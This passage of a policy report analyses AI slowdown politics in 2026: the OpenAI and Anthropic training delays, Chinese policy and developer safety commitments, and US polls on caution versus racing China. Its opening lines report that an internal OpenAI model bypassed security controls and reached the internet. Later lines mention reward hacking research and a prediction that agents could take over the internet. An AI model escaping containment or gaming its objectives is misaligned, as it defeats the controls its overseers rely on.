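*Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training in September after the discovery that an internal model had bypassed security controls and reached the internet. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported on October 23 that the company had resumed training after tightening its security and cutting off internet access. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) dates the restart to October 1,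 after an 11-day pause. If, as Condon reported, OpenAI decided to pause only after disclosing other incidents on September 25, the pause would have been shorter than 11 days.

OpenAI stopped because something had gone wrong and started again once it had dealt with the fault. Stopping for a fault is careful, but pacing means accepting slower progress when nothing has visibly broken. OpenAI did say it expected to have to "hit pause" again, so repeated stops could slow its overall progress.

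Anthropic's November delay comes closer to pacing, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. He moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of training a model, from November to January. The delay does not cover the rest of the company's research and development (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January*, 2026), so Anthropic can keep improving its existing models.

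ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's view that six weeks is "substantial" in this industry. It also reports an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic had stopped all its work for six weeks, at double speed it would still have made as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92. One delay of this length therefore takes away a small part of the recent acceleration.

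Some of Anthropic's other measures could matter more if they last. Nolan reported that it is moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved. It has limited its own employees' use of a new frontier model while it strengthens its monitoring. It will not use a model that advances the frontier for research meant to make later models more capable for 14 days after training it. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments (Parekh (2026), in *AI*).

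Hassabis, Musk and Nadella also spoke in favor of slowing down, but accounts of their support contain no mention of delays at their own companies. Even Anthropic's delay is only partly complete. As of early December, the company has held back a project due to start in November, but it has not yet had to decide whether to begin in January.

### What else could have changed the labs' minds

Several other pressures grew during 2026, and their timing helps separate them. The Hugging Face breach is the best explanation for OpenAI's pause in July, since Altman named it as the cause and acted soon afterward. Amodei also gave it as one of his two reasons in September. But the breach cannot explain Anthropic's call for a pause mechanism, because Anthropic made that call on June 4, almost seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

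Faster AI-driven research fits the June date better. Anthropic published the figure for code written by Claude alongside its call, and Amodei listed recursive self-improvement first in September. METR's estimate suggests the acceleration was real. A company that sees its own models improving faster than its safety research has a reason to slow down that is unrelated to official language, and may have the evidence months before outsiders do.

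Pressure from staff and former staff also grew. Several prominent safety researchers broke with Anthropic during the year, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, Nolan reported. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety. Skilled researchers are scarce, so a lab that loses their trust becomes less competitive. Amodei describes recruitment as a way to spread good practice. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then take more interest in the policy.

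Sacks's explanation, that the labs fear lawsuits, accounts for some of their conduct. A company that might have to pay for a damaging cyberattack has reason to hold back a risky release and tighten its security, as both OpenAI and Anthropic did. Fear of lawsuits is a less convincing explanation for Amodei's essays, because a lawyer worried about liability would be unlikely to want the chief executive to predict that agents like the company's own could soon take over the internet.

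Anthropic's planned share sale gave it another motive. Five days after the first essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares on the promise of a $30 trillion market. A general slowdown could help Anthropic keep its lead, and a reputation for prudence might reassure investors. Karpf concluded that the industry should not regulate itself, which is sensible advice even if Amodei was sincere.

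The order of events fits this suspicion in part. Before the sale on November 19, Anthropic asked others to slow down and let in evaluators. It announced the delay in pretraining 11 days after the sale, when it already had investors' money. It may have waited because it expected investors to object, but they do not seem to have done so. The shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Rumors the weekend before that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption could have contributed. Still, the rise is some evidence against the claim that financial markets would punish a lab for waiting six weeks.

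These causes explain why the labs became more willing to slow down, but they do not rule out that official talk made the labs less willing than they would otherwise have been. The labs might have slowed down sooner, or for longer, if the president had encouraged them. The official message hardly varied all year, so it cannot explain the change, but it could have limited or delayed it. There is no way to check this by comparing 2026 with the same year without victory framing.

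### American competitors or China?

The conditions that developers attached to a larger slowdown are the best remaining evidence for the narrower claim. They would need to reflect concern about China in particular to support it, since American labs would ask for common rules even if they competed only with one another.

Amodei's estimates suggest that American competitors constrain him more than Chinese ones do. He said that US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between 12 and 23 percent of a 6-to-12-month lead over China, but almost half of a lead over the nearest American lab if "a few months" means three.

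According to Nolan, Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself and proposed that Congress require one of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Amodei was therefore willing to wait four to six times as long if a law also bound his American competitors, even though it would not bind developers in China. If fear of China were his main reason for not waiting longer, such a law would solve little, and he would probably have made the longer wait depend on a Chinese promise to do the same.

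Amodei wanted tighter export controls alongside the new law, to make it harder for Chinese labs to catch up during an American slowdown. Anthropic had made a similar case in its policy paper on competition with China. In Amodei's plan, containing China is part of what makes the slowdown feasible. Calls to contain China can therefore accompany support for slowing down, although the combination may make Beijing less willing to take the third step of his plan.

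Amodei still rejects a full pause, the form of slowing to which China matters most. As expected, his first reason is the threat from authoritarian states. It does not follow that he learned this argument from Trump, because he was already making it in January for reasons of his own, and he has good information about Chinese models.

Congress may soon provide a better test if it considers a waiting period that binds only American labs. Labs that asked for common rules would then have to say whether they still want them when Chinese developers are not bound. Support from a lab would suggest that its American competitors had been the main obstacle to slowing down. If a lab objected that China will not wait, that would fit the narrower claim, but a lab that disliked the rule for other reasons could make the same argument.

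## China: official self-reliance and what Chinese developers promise

A mutual slowdown would need China's government to agree and its AI companies to comply. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable models. The companies release these models with open weights, so anyone with enough computing power can download and run them.

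Chinese officials seldom describe AI as a race that one country will win. They talk instead about containment and self-reliance, which gives them a reason to distrust foreigners who ask China to slow down, but no obvious reason to oppose safety tests at home.

### Self-reliance, applications and safety

In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China should achieve self-reliance in AI through a "new whole-nation system". Under this system the state directs money, universities and companies toward a chosen goal, in this case advanced chips and basic software. In the same speech Xi warned that AI carried risks unlike any before and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, found that since DeepSeek's R1, China has pursued self-sufficiency in every layer of AI technology while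 talking more concretely about catastrophic risks.

The Chinese government's main AI program focuses on adoption. In the AI+ Initiative of August 2025, the State Council set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Transformer points out that the document never mentions AGI or superintelligence. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This wording is cautious compared with the government's other goals, which have numbers and dates.

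Chinese officials' speeches on AI usually mention safety as well as growth. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven most senior officials, warned of unrestrained AI competition at the World Economic Forum in January 2025, according to *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI. He said a driver could not step on the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes worked.

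Xi offered "four views" on AI at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. The first was about openness and the second about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces the pairing to a 2014 slogan of Xi's in which development and security depend on each other, and notes that China's main regulation on generative AI calls for "equal emphasis" on both. A Chinese official who wants a safety rule can therefore quote Xi in its favor. But the slogan doesn't specify which goal takes priority when they conflict, and Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided this for open-weight models.

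Chinese officials don't always rank AI risks the way Western safety researchers do. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a state-linked think tank that rated loss of control over general AI a medium-to-low priority for governance. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the AI regulator was warning about loss of control and the use of AI in biology.

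### American controls as a lesson in self-reliance

Chinese ministries present American restrictions as attempts to keep a monopoly. In April 2026, when Washington accused China of taking intellectual property from AI labs, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson called the claim groundless and told the United States to end its "technological coercion" (Xinhua, *China urges US to stop technological coercion*, 2026).

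China's Ministry of Commerce gave the fullest version on September 9, the day after three US security agencies accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation. In *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the spokesperson replied that developers everywhere use distillation, including American ones who learn from Chinese models, and accused Washington of protecting a monopoly on computing power so that "only the US can win, rather than humanity as a whole". The spokesperson said China would retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies, but was also willing to discuss AI risks in a dialogue that the two presidents had agreed to hold.

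The ministry thus treated victory framing as an American habit and offered cooperation as the Chinese alternative. This is also a framing, and it is useful for a country that is behind in chips. *China advances global AI governance in a comprehensive manner* (2026), from the party newspaper People's Daily, draws a similar contrast. It takes up a comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, which call for strict control, and nuclear energy, which countries can share, and concludes that AI should be a public good rather than a tool of monopoly.

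Chinese leaders do, however, invoke the atomic bomb when they talk about chips. In April 2018, days after Washington cut the telecom company ZTE off from American parts, Xi said during a visit to Wuhan that China had built its nuclear weapons and first satellite under a foreign blockade by tightening its belt, and that it should develop key technologies the same way. His lesson about endurance and state direction suits a chip industry that has to replace foreign machines one by one. It doesn't imply that AI itself is a weapon that one country must get first. But officials who tell the story this way treat foreign restrictions as part of the evidence that a project matters, so tighter controls strengthen their case.

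### What developers have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments organized through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank. They promised to set up safety teams, test models for dangerous behavior, protect data, tell users about their models' limits and support research on frontier risks. The companies did not name a level of danger at which they would stop, so a competitor clause would serve no purpose.

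AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that the companies renewed the commitments in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but that DeepSeek and some other leading firms did not take part. A few Chinese companies, including Zhipu (now Z.ai), had also signed the 2024 international commitments in Seoul, under which developers were to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for stopping. AI Frontiers found that none of the Chinese signatories had published such a framework, though compliance elsewhere was also uneven.

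Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, wrote the most detailed Chinese framework with Concordia AI and published test results alongside it. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, which compete for customers in a way the institute does not, have the most to lose from a binding promise and have published the least.

Chinese developers have published some information about their safety work. Concordia AI's briefs for autumn 2026 cover a new safety department at ByteDance and DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, in which an AI agent finds a way to score well without doing its task. These are signs of safety work inside the companies, but outsiders can't hold a company to them. Concordia AI also tests frontier models through a monitoring project, and reported in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold.

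### Duties in law

Chinese developers work under more binding rules than these promises suggest. Since August 2023, most companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess its safety and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Models must pass government reviews before release, but the rules do not cover later changes (Hajdari 2026, *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*). The 2023 regulation exempts research and internal use, so it controls access to finished products but does not restrict training.

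Much of the review concerns politics. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* cites research showing that political requirements are increasingly built into the technical standards for generative AI. A company could therefore spend weeks making a model avoid forbidden topics without checking whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Regulators could add such checks without a new law. *AI Policy in China*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, suggests asking developers to include biological risks in the self-assessments they already file.

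| Measure | What it asks of developers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (2023) | Safety assessment and registration before offering a public service | Binding |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | A published framework with thresholds for stopping | Voluntary |
| Industry commitments (2024, renewed 2025) | Safety teams, testing, disclosure, research | Voluntary |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (third version, 2026) | Attention to a long list of risks, with suggested safeguards | Not binding |
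| CAICT safety assessments (2026) | Tests for which companies can register | Voluntary |
| Draft export controls (October 2026) | No exports of AI tools that generate malware; limits on tools that find software flaws | Binding if adopted |

China's binding rules cover almost nothing about extreme risks. The CAC has avoided new binding rules since those on generative AI and instead updates the governance framework each year, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. A 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but gave developers no new binding duties, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports.

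The framework may still matter. A second Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis suggests that it could preview technical standards and possibly regulations. The standards committee that helped release the framework has since created an AI safety working group, and in February 2026 CAICT added frontier risks to its own safety tests, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

### Moonshot trims a model's hacking skills

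The clearest case of a Chinese developer giving up capability for safety came in late October 2026, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data and from the practice environments in which the model learned by trial and error. It tried to preserve the model's ordinary programming ability. It said it did not want its open weights to advance "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026).

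The removal lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of a possible 57.5-point gain. The new model still scores more than twice as high as the old one, presumably because much of the skill used to write and debug software also helps in breaking it.

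Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot's account frank and unusual for a product launch, but points out that nobody outside the company could check the figures until it released the weights, which it promised to do by November 4. Once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can also train the missing material back in. Moonshot cannot recall the weights after others have copied them, so it has to take any precautions before release. A closed developer can still withdraw a model after release, as Anthropic had to in June.

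The promise is also loose. If the "absolute frontier" includes closed American models, Moonshot can release a model with any hacking ability that falls short of theirs. On that reading, it could have released a much better hacking model in July without breaking the promise, because British government tests found that Kimi K3 was far behind the frontier in cyber skills, though close to it on popular benchmarks (The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026)). Moonshot's promise therefore resembles the exception in Meta's framework, under which a danger counts only if the company's own model adds to it.

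Beijing may have influenced Moonshot's decision to weaken one of its model's abilities. Days before the announcement, the government had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools. Moonshot must have chosen its training data before then, but it could have known what officials were planning. It might also have wanted to reassure foreign customers, or have been independently worried about misuse. Whatever its motive, Moonshot still released the model and did not slow down.

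Z.ai came closer to slowing down, though only in the mildest form, a delayed release. It released GLM-5.3 in stages and did not make the weights downloadable until October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026).

### Replies to the Western slowdown calls

Hajdari reported that Beijing showed no sign of wanting to slow down when employees of American labs asked for ways to pace AI in July 2026. China was offering to help write global rules for AI, but not rules about how fast to develop it. Xi had just launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, with 29 founding members, none of them a major Western democracy. He had also urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI.

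Officials answered Amodei's September essay more sharply. Besides a slowdown, he had asked for continued limits on chip sales to China and called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, said the essay was full of containment provisions and called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI (Castillo and Chan (2026), in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). The accusation has a basis in the chip limits. Amodei presented them as a way to make an American slowdown safe, but Chinese readers took them as the purpose of the plan.

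*Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that three researchers made the same case in Global Times. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, said Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at an institute in Shenzhen, argued that once people describe AI as deciding national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure". His point also applies to Chinese companies.

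Babic, a professor at the University of Hong Kong, also criticized the essay, calling it "an attempt to hang on to a vanishing market lead" (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*). In the same article, George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said China needed no American permission to speed up or slow down.

In comments to Castillo and Chan, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, a New York policy institute, asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to computing power. Goldstein and Salib proposed trading chip access for a slowdown. Amodei asked for restraint while continuing to deny China chips.

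Not all Chinese reactions were hostile. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) describes how AI Era, an influential account on the messaging app WeChat, had earnestly summarized Amodei's January essay and called him "gentle and elegant". Some in the West argue that one lab stopping alone would fall behind without making anyone safer, and an AI governance center at Fudan University in Shanghai described this argument as pragmatic. The head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency, called for faster work on a system to manage AI risks. All three accepted that frontier AI is dangerous, but that does not show they would trust an American plan to slow it.

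These sources contain little from Chinese labs themselves. Castillo and Chan and Hajdari quote Chinese officials but no head of a Chinese lab. The headlines of Concordia AI's September and October briefs mention a staged release, a safety department and Moonshot's curbs, but not a pause in any training run.

The two governments agreed in late September on a hotline for AI incidents. Either country can accept a hotline without slowing down or conceding that its rival should stay ahead. But Trump soon rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

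### Did American language weaken China's safety advocates?

One participant at the 2025 Shanghai conference complained that the White House's "global dominance" line had hurt Chinese supporters of guardrails. Xiao Qian's argument in *Beyond the AI Race* may explain why. Xiao argues that when officials describe AI as a race, speed becomes the priority, sharing information becomes politically sensitive, and anyone who proposes cooperation seems to be conceding an advantage.

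Chinese safety work continued after the American plan came out, which suggests that the plan did not seriously damage the case for safety in Beijing. Within two months, the government published a second version of its governance framework. It then set up the working group, extended CAICT's tests and published a third version in September 2026. Most of these steps were voluntary, so American language might still have helped to discourage binding rules. But the CAC was already reluctant to write such rules, and a desire for economic growth explains that reluctance at least as well as American language does.

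Xiao's argument applies better to international cooperation than to domestic testing. A Chinese official can support a domestic test without looking weak, because it gives nothing to the United States. But supporters of a mutual slowdown must explain why China should slow down while it is behind and under export controls. American talk of containing China, and the controls themselves, make that harder to explain.

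Abiri, who teaches at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that officials and companies in both countries use the rivalry to justify lighter regulation. Chinese companies can make this argument without believing in a winner-take-all race, by saying that regulation would further handicap a country already short of chips.

### Who can order a slowdown

Beijing has more ways to stop its companies than Washington does. It already reviews public AI services before release, while Trump's June order only asks American companies to submit models for up to 30 days. It can also give companies instructions without a published law, as it did when it told technology giants to stop buying Nvidia's chips. It gave that order to promote self-reliance, even though it deprived the companies of some of the best hardware they could get. It has not used the same power to stop a training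 run on safety grounds.

The draft export controls of October 2026 would give Beijing another means of control. They cover 23 AI technologies and cite the danger of attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems. Some foreign users feared that Beijing would cut off the open models they depend on. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, concluded that Beijing was not doing so now but was making clear that it could. The United States had used the same kind of law four months earlier to ban two of Anthropic's models. Both governments were responding to the danger of cyberattacks, which they could explain in terms of national security, and neither limited how fast anyone could develop AI.

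This suggests that Chinese developers' willingness to slow down matters less than American developers'. If Xi decided that a mutual pause served China, the labs would probably comply whatever they had promised, and if he decided against one, their own safety frameworks would make little difference. Chinese companies' promises are therefore a poor guide to whether China would join an agreement, though they do affect how carefully the companies test in the meantime.

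### Does chip scarcity already impose one?

Chhabra (2025), who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told the Senate that China meaningfully lags only in computing power. This shortage is arguably already slowing Chinese developers, though not by their choice.

A lab that chooses to slow down can use the extra time for safety research, but one that is short of chips has to divide a smaller supply between safety and everything else. Hajdari reports that many Chinese labs lack the computing power for extensive safety training and have concentrated on raw capability. If that is right, chip controls slow Chinese AI and also make it less safe at a given level of ability, and a Chinese lab's thin safety record may reflect a shortage of computing power as much as its attitude to safety.

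China's AI industry is also adapting its hardware, models and data to work around the shortage of computing power, according to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). After R1's release, a Chinese engineer replied to Amodei that export controls might change the pace of competition but would not stop the world's progress toward more advanced AI. Geopolitechs translated the reply in *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*.

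### Can developers contradict the official line?

Amodei told the public that AI must slow down while the president was calling the idea a hoax, and Anthropic kept selling its models. But American developers are not entirely free to defy the government. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to remove safeguards to allow unrestricted military use, and Trump barred it from federal contracts. ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW* quotes a Chinese comment that such idealists are "destined to be crushed under the wheels of power".

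The head of a Chinese lab would take a greater risk by publicly opposing Xi's policy and has fewer places to do so. Since that policy already includes safety, a lab can ask for more caution without opposing it. It would be much harder for a lab to say that the American controls are justified, or that China should accept second place for a while. The agreement among the researchers in Global Times is weak evidence of what Chinese experts think, because a state newspaper chose them and probably would not have printed the opposite view. Censorship also makes silence hard to interpret, since a lab that says nothing about pacing may oppose it, be indifferent to it, or support it but be careful not to say so.

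Translation can also introduce errors. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a document on AI *anquan* may concern models escaping human control, hackers or forbidden political content. The term that translators render as "AGI" is closer to "general-purpose AI" and sounds less momentous in Chinese. Reports can also misstate what a quotation was about. Stan reported that the Commerce Ministry had called Amodei's essay further proof of American "technological hegemony", but three days before the essay appeared, the ministry had used nearly the same words about the American distillation advisory. The ministry may have repeated itself, or a reporter may have attached the words to the wrong text.

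### Catching up without a finish line

Evidence beyond the wording of official plans also supports the view that Beijing is not racing toward AGI. The government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, which a state-led AGI project would need. Transformer also compares Zhipu's total funding of around $2 billion with the $13 billion that Microsoft alone put into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will produce AGI. Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, and Zhu Songchun, who heads a Beijing institute for general AI, both think AGI would need a body that can act in the physical world.

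Chinese models have nevertheless come close to the best American ones. Hajdari cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, in which the top American model led the top Chinese one by 39 points, or 2.7 percent, in March. If these points work like chess ratings, as they usually do in such rankings, people comparing the two models' answers would prefer the American one about 56 percent of the time. Shen's *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026) reported in July that Z.ai's models were closing the gap quickly. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. In *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026), the Beijing city government celebrated Kimi K3 for coming close to the leading closed models.

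The two bodies of evidence are compatible, since Chinese companies and officials can want to catch up without expecting a final winner. An American lab deciding how long it can wait has more reason to consider the size of the gap than Beijing's intentions, though these matter more for a treaty. A government that wants AI mainly for factories and hospitals would lose less by accepting a limit on the most powerful systems than one that expected those systems to determine who rules the world.

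The accusation that Chinese labs distill American models complicates the American argument that China will not wait. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax, of copying from its models on an industrial scale, and Chhabra had told senators that such copying lets Chinese labs stay right behind American ones. Beijing denies wrongdoing. But if the accusations are correct, China's speed depends partly on how fast American labs move, and Chinese labs would have less to copy if American labs slowed down.

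## Surveys and experiments on how much caution the public accepts

Race talk might also make the public less tolerant of caution. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning people to read different texts, but few have done so for AI and China. Most of the evidence comes from polls that use the same wording for everyone, so they don't show how different wording would have changed the answers.

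### What a message about China changed

The most direct experiment dates from 2018. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, used a sample of 2,000 American adults from the polling firm YouGov. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an "AI arms race" was beginning between the United States and China. One group read nothing more, and each of the others read one further message:

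- The nationalist message reported calls for the government to invest much more in AI to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked White House memo that compared China's program to the Manhattan Project.
- The warning about war described rival armies rushing out systems they could not fully understand or control. It quoted Elon Musk on the risk of a third world war.
- The appeal to common humanity gave the same warning, but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on both the dangers of AI and its promise for the whole world.

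People then rated two proposals. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, "even if doing so requires giving up some of the U.S.'s advantages". The full answers, in Appendix B of the report, differ little between the groups.

| Further text | Agree on investing | Disagree on investing | Agree on cooperating | Disagree on cooperating |
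|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist message | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| Warning about war | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

Only the warning about war had a statistically significant effect, and only on support for military investment. Zhang and Dafoe report that support dropped by 27 percent, although agreement fell only from 49 to 46 percent. The 27 percent appears to be the relative fall in the average rating, from about 0.61 to 0.45 on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). In their *Executive summary*, they describe the effect as slight.

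The nationalist message had no detectable effect on agreement with either proposal. It may have had no effect, or the experiment may have missed a modest one, because with about 500 people in each group, differences of up to about six percentage points could arise by chance. Support for cooperation was three points lower among people who read the nationalist message. Critics of race talk would expect a fall, but one this small could also be due to chance.

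Even the people who got no further text had just read about an arms race, so the experiment measured what a nationalist argument adds to race framing and could not measure the effect of race framing itself. Neither proposal was about slowing down, and someone can want more money for military AI and also want OpenAI to test its models for longer.

Many people saw no conflict between the two proposals. The correlation between the ratings was only −0.05, whereas it would have been close to −1 if everyone who favored one proposal had opposed the other. Among people who read the warning about war it was −0.12 (*Appendix C*), so even they saw little conflict. Zhang and Dafoe concluded that anyone who warns the public about an arms race has to explain the trade-off, because people will otherwise support both building up and cooperating.

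### Hostile descriptions and fear of AI

A message that presents China as hostile might have more effect than one that, like the leaked memo, presents it as capable. The policy adviser Lorenzo Falcucci raised this concern in a letter to Singapore's Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). He cited a study in which negative descriptions of adversaries increased public resistance to cooperating against common threats, and argued that Dario Amodei had undermined his own slowdown plan by calling China a "grave danger" while asking democracies to negotiate with it. Falcucci did not name the study or give the size of the effect, and he acknowledged that the study concerned the public and not political leaders. The effect is plausible, but readers cannot judge from his letter how much it matters for AI.

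No published experiment from 2024 to 2026 seems to have compared how randomly assigned groups view the same safety rule with and without a warning that China could pull ahead. Nobody appears to have tested how talk of American chip controls affects opinion in China, either.

People who fear AI do not necessarily want restraint. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) analyzed a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of its military uses. Hawkish people were also more supportive. The researchers suggest that some people regard military AI as dangerous but strategically necessary. This correlation does not show that fear causes the support, but it fits the worry that warnings about AI can strengthen the case for racing when people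 also fear a rival.

### Polls that do not mention China

Americans favor caution by wide margins when survey questions don't mention China. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a 2025 Gallup survey in which 80 percent wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI, even if that meant slower development. Only 9 percent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology, so sponsor bias toward regulation is unlikely to explain the result.

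Polls from 2026 also found majority support for caution on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March, and 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In *Trump and AI*, a mid-September poll of likely voters, 76 percent put safety first and 12 percent put innovation first. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported at the end of September that 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies.

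Between September 24 and 28, two weeks after Amodei called for a slowdown, the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States, and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Among Democrats, 76 percent said too fast, as did 54 percent of Republicans.

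Most of these questions mention no tradeoff, so people who say that AI is moving too fast have not said what they would give up to slow it down. Gallup's question mentioned a mild tradeoff, slower development.

### Polls that mention China or the American lead

Some pollsters ask only whether the United States should lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72 percent of Americans rated the importance of US leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and calls this a "resounding yes" to the idea of a race the country must win. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that 43 percent called US leadership extremely or very important. The results are closer than these figures suggest, because RAND counted everyone above the middle of its scale, while Pew's 43 percent excludes people who answered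 "somewhat important". Including them would raise Pew's total to 77 percent.

Neither pollster mentioned a cost to safety, so neither result shows that people would give up safety to lead. Change Research put the trade-off to 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In the firm's survey a year earlier, most voters supported keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress. Swartz concludes that voters want both safety and the lead, but that most choose safety when they have to pick.

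In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about 8 in 10 voters favored a careful approach that manages potential risks, and 2 in 10 favored rapid advances "to stay ahead of countries like China" (Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*). When Politico's pollsters asked in September 2026 whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk from AI, people were much more evenly split, although 63 percent thought there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity (Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead.

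| Source | Date | Cost of caution in the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trump and AI* | September 2026 | None | 76% safety, 12% innovation |
| Vigers and Lall | 2025 | Slower development | 80% keep the rules, 9% go as fast as possible |
| Balara | December 2025 | None stated, but the alternative is staying ahead of China | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Swartz | April 2026 | Possibly losing the lead to China | A majority for stricter rules |
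| Goddard | September 2026 | Slowing down and possibly falling behind | Split |

Mentioning China does not seem to reduce support for caution much by itself, since the Fox result is about as lopsided as Gallup's. Support looks weaker when people have to accept that the United States might fall behind. The type of policy may also matter. Change Research asked about rules and Politico about slowing down, and voters may believe that good rules would slow the country down only a little.

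These comparisons are only suggestive, because the pollsters surveyed different people in different months and gave them different answer choices. Politico published its results just after Trump denounced the labs' call for a slowdown, so the news could have influenced the answers as much as the wording did.

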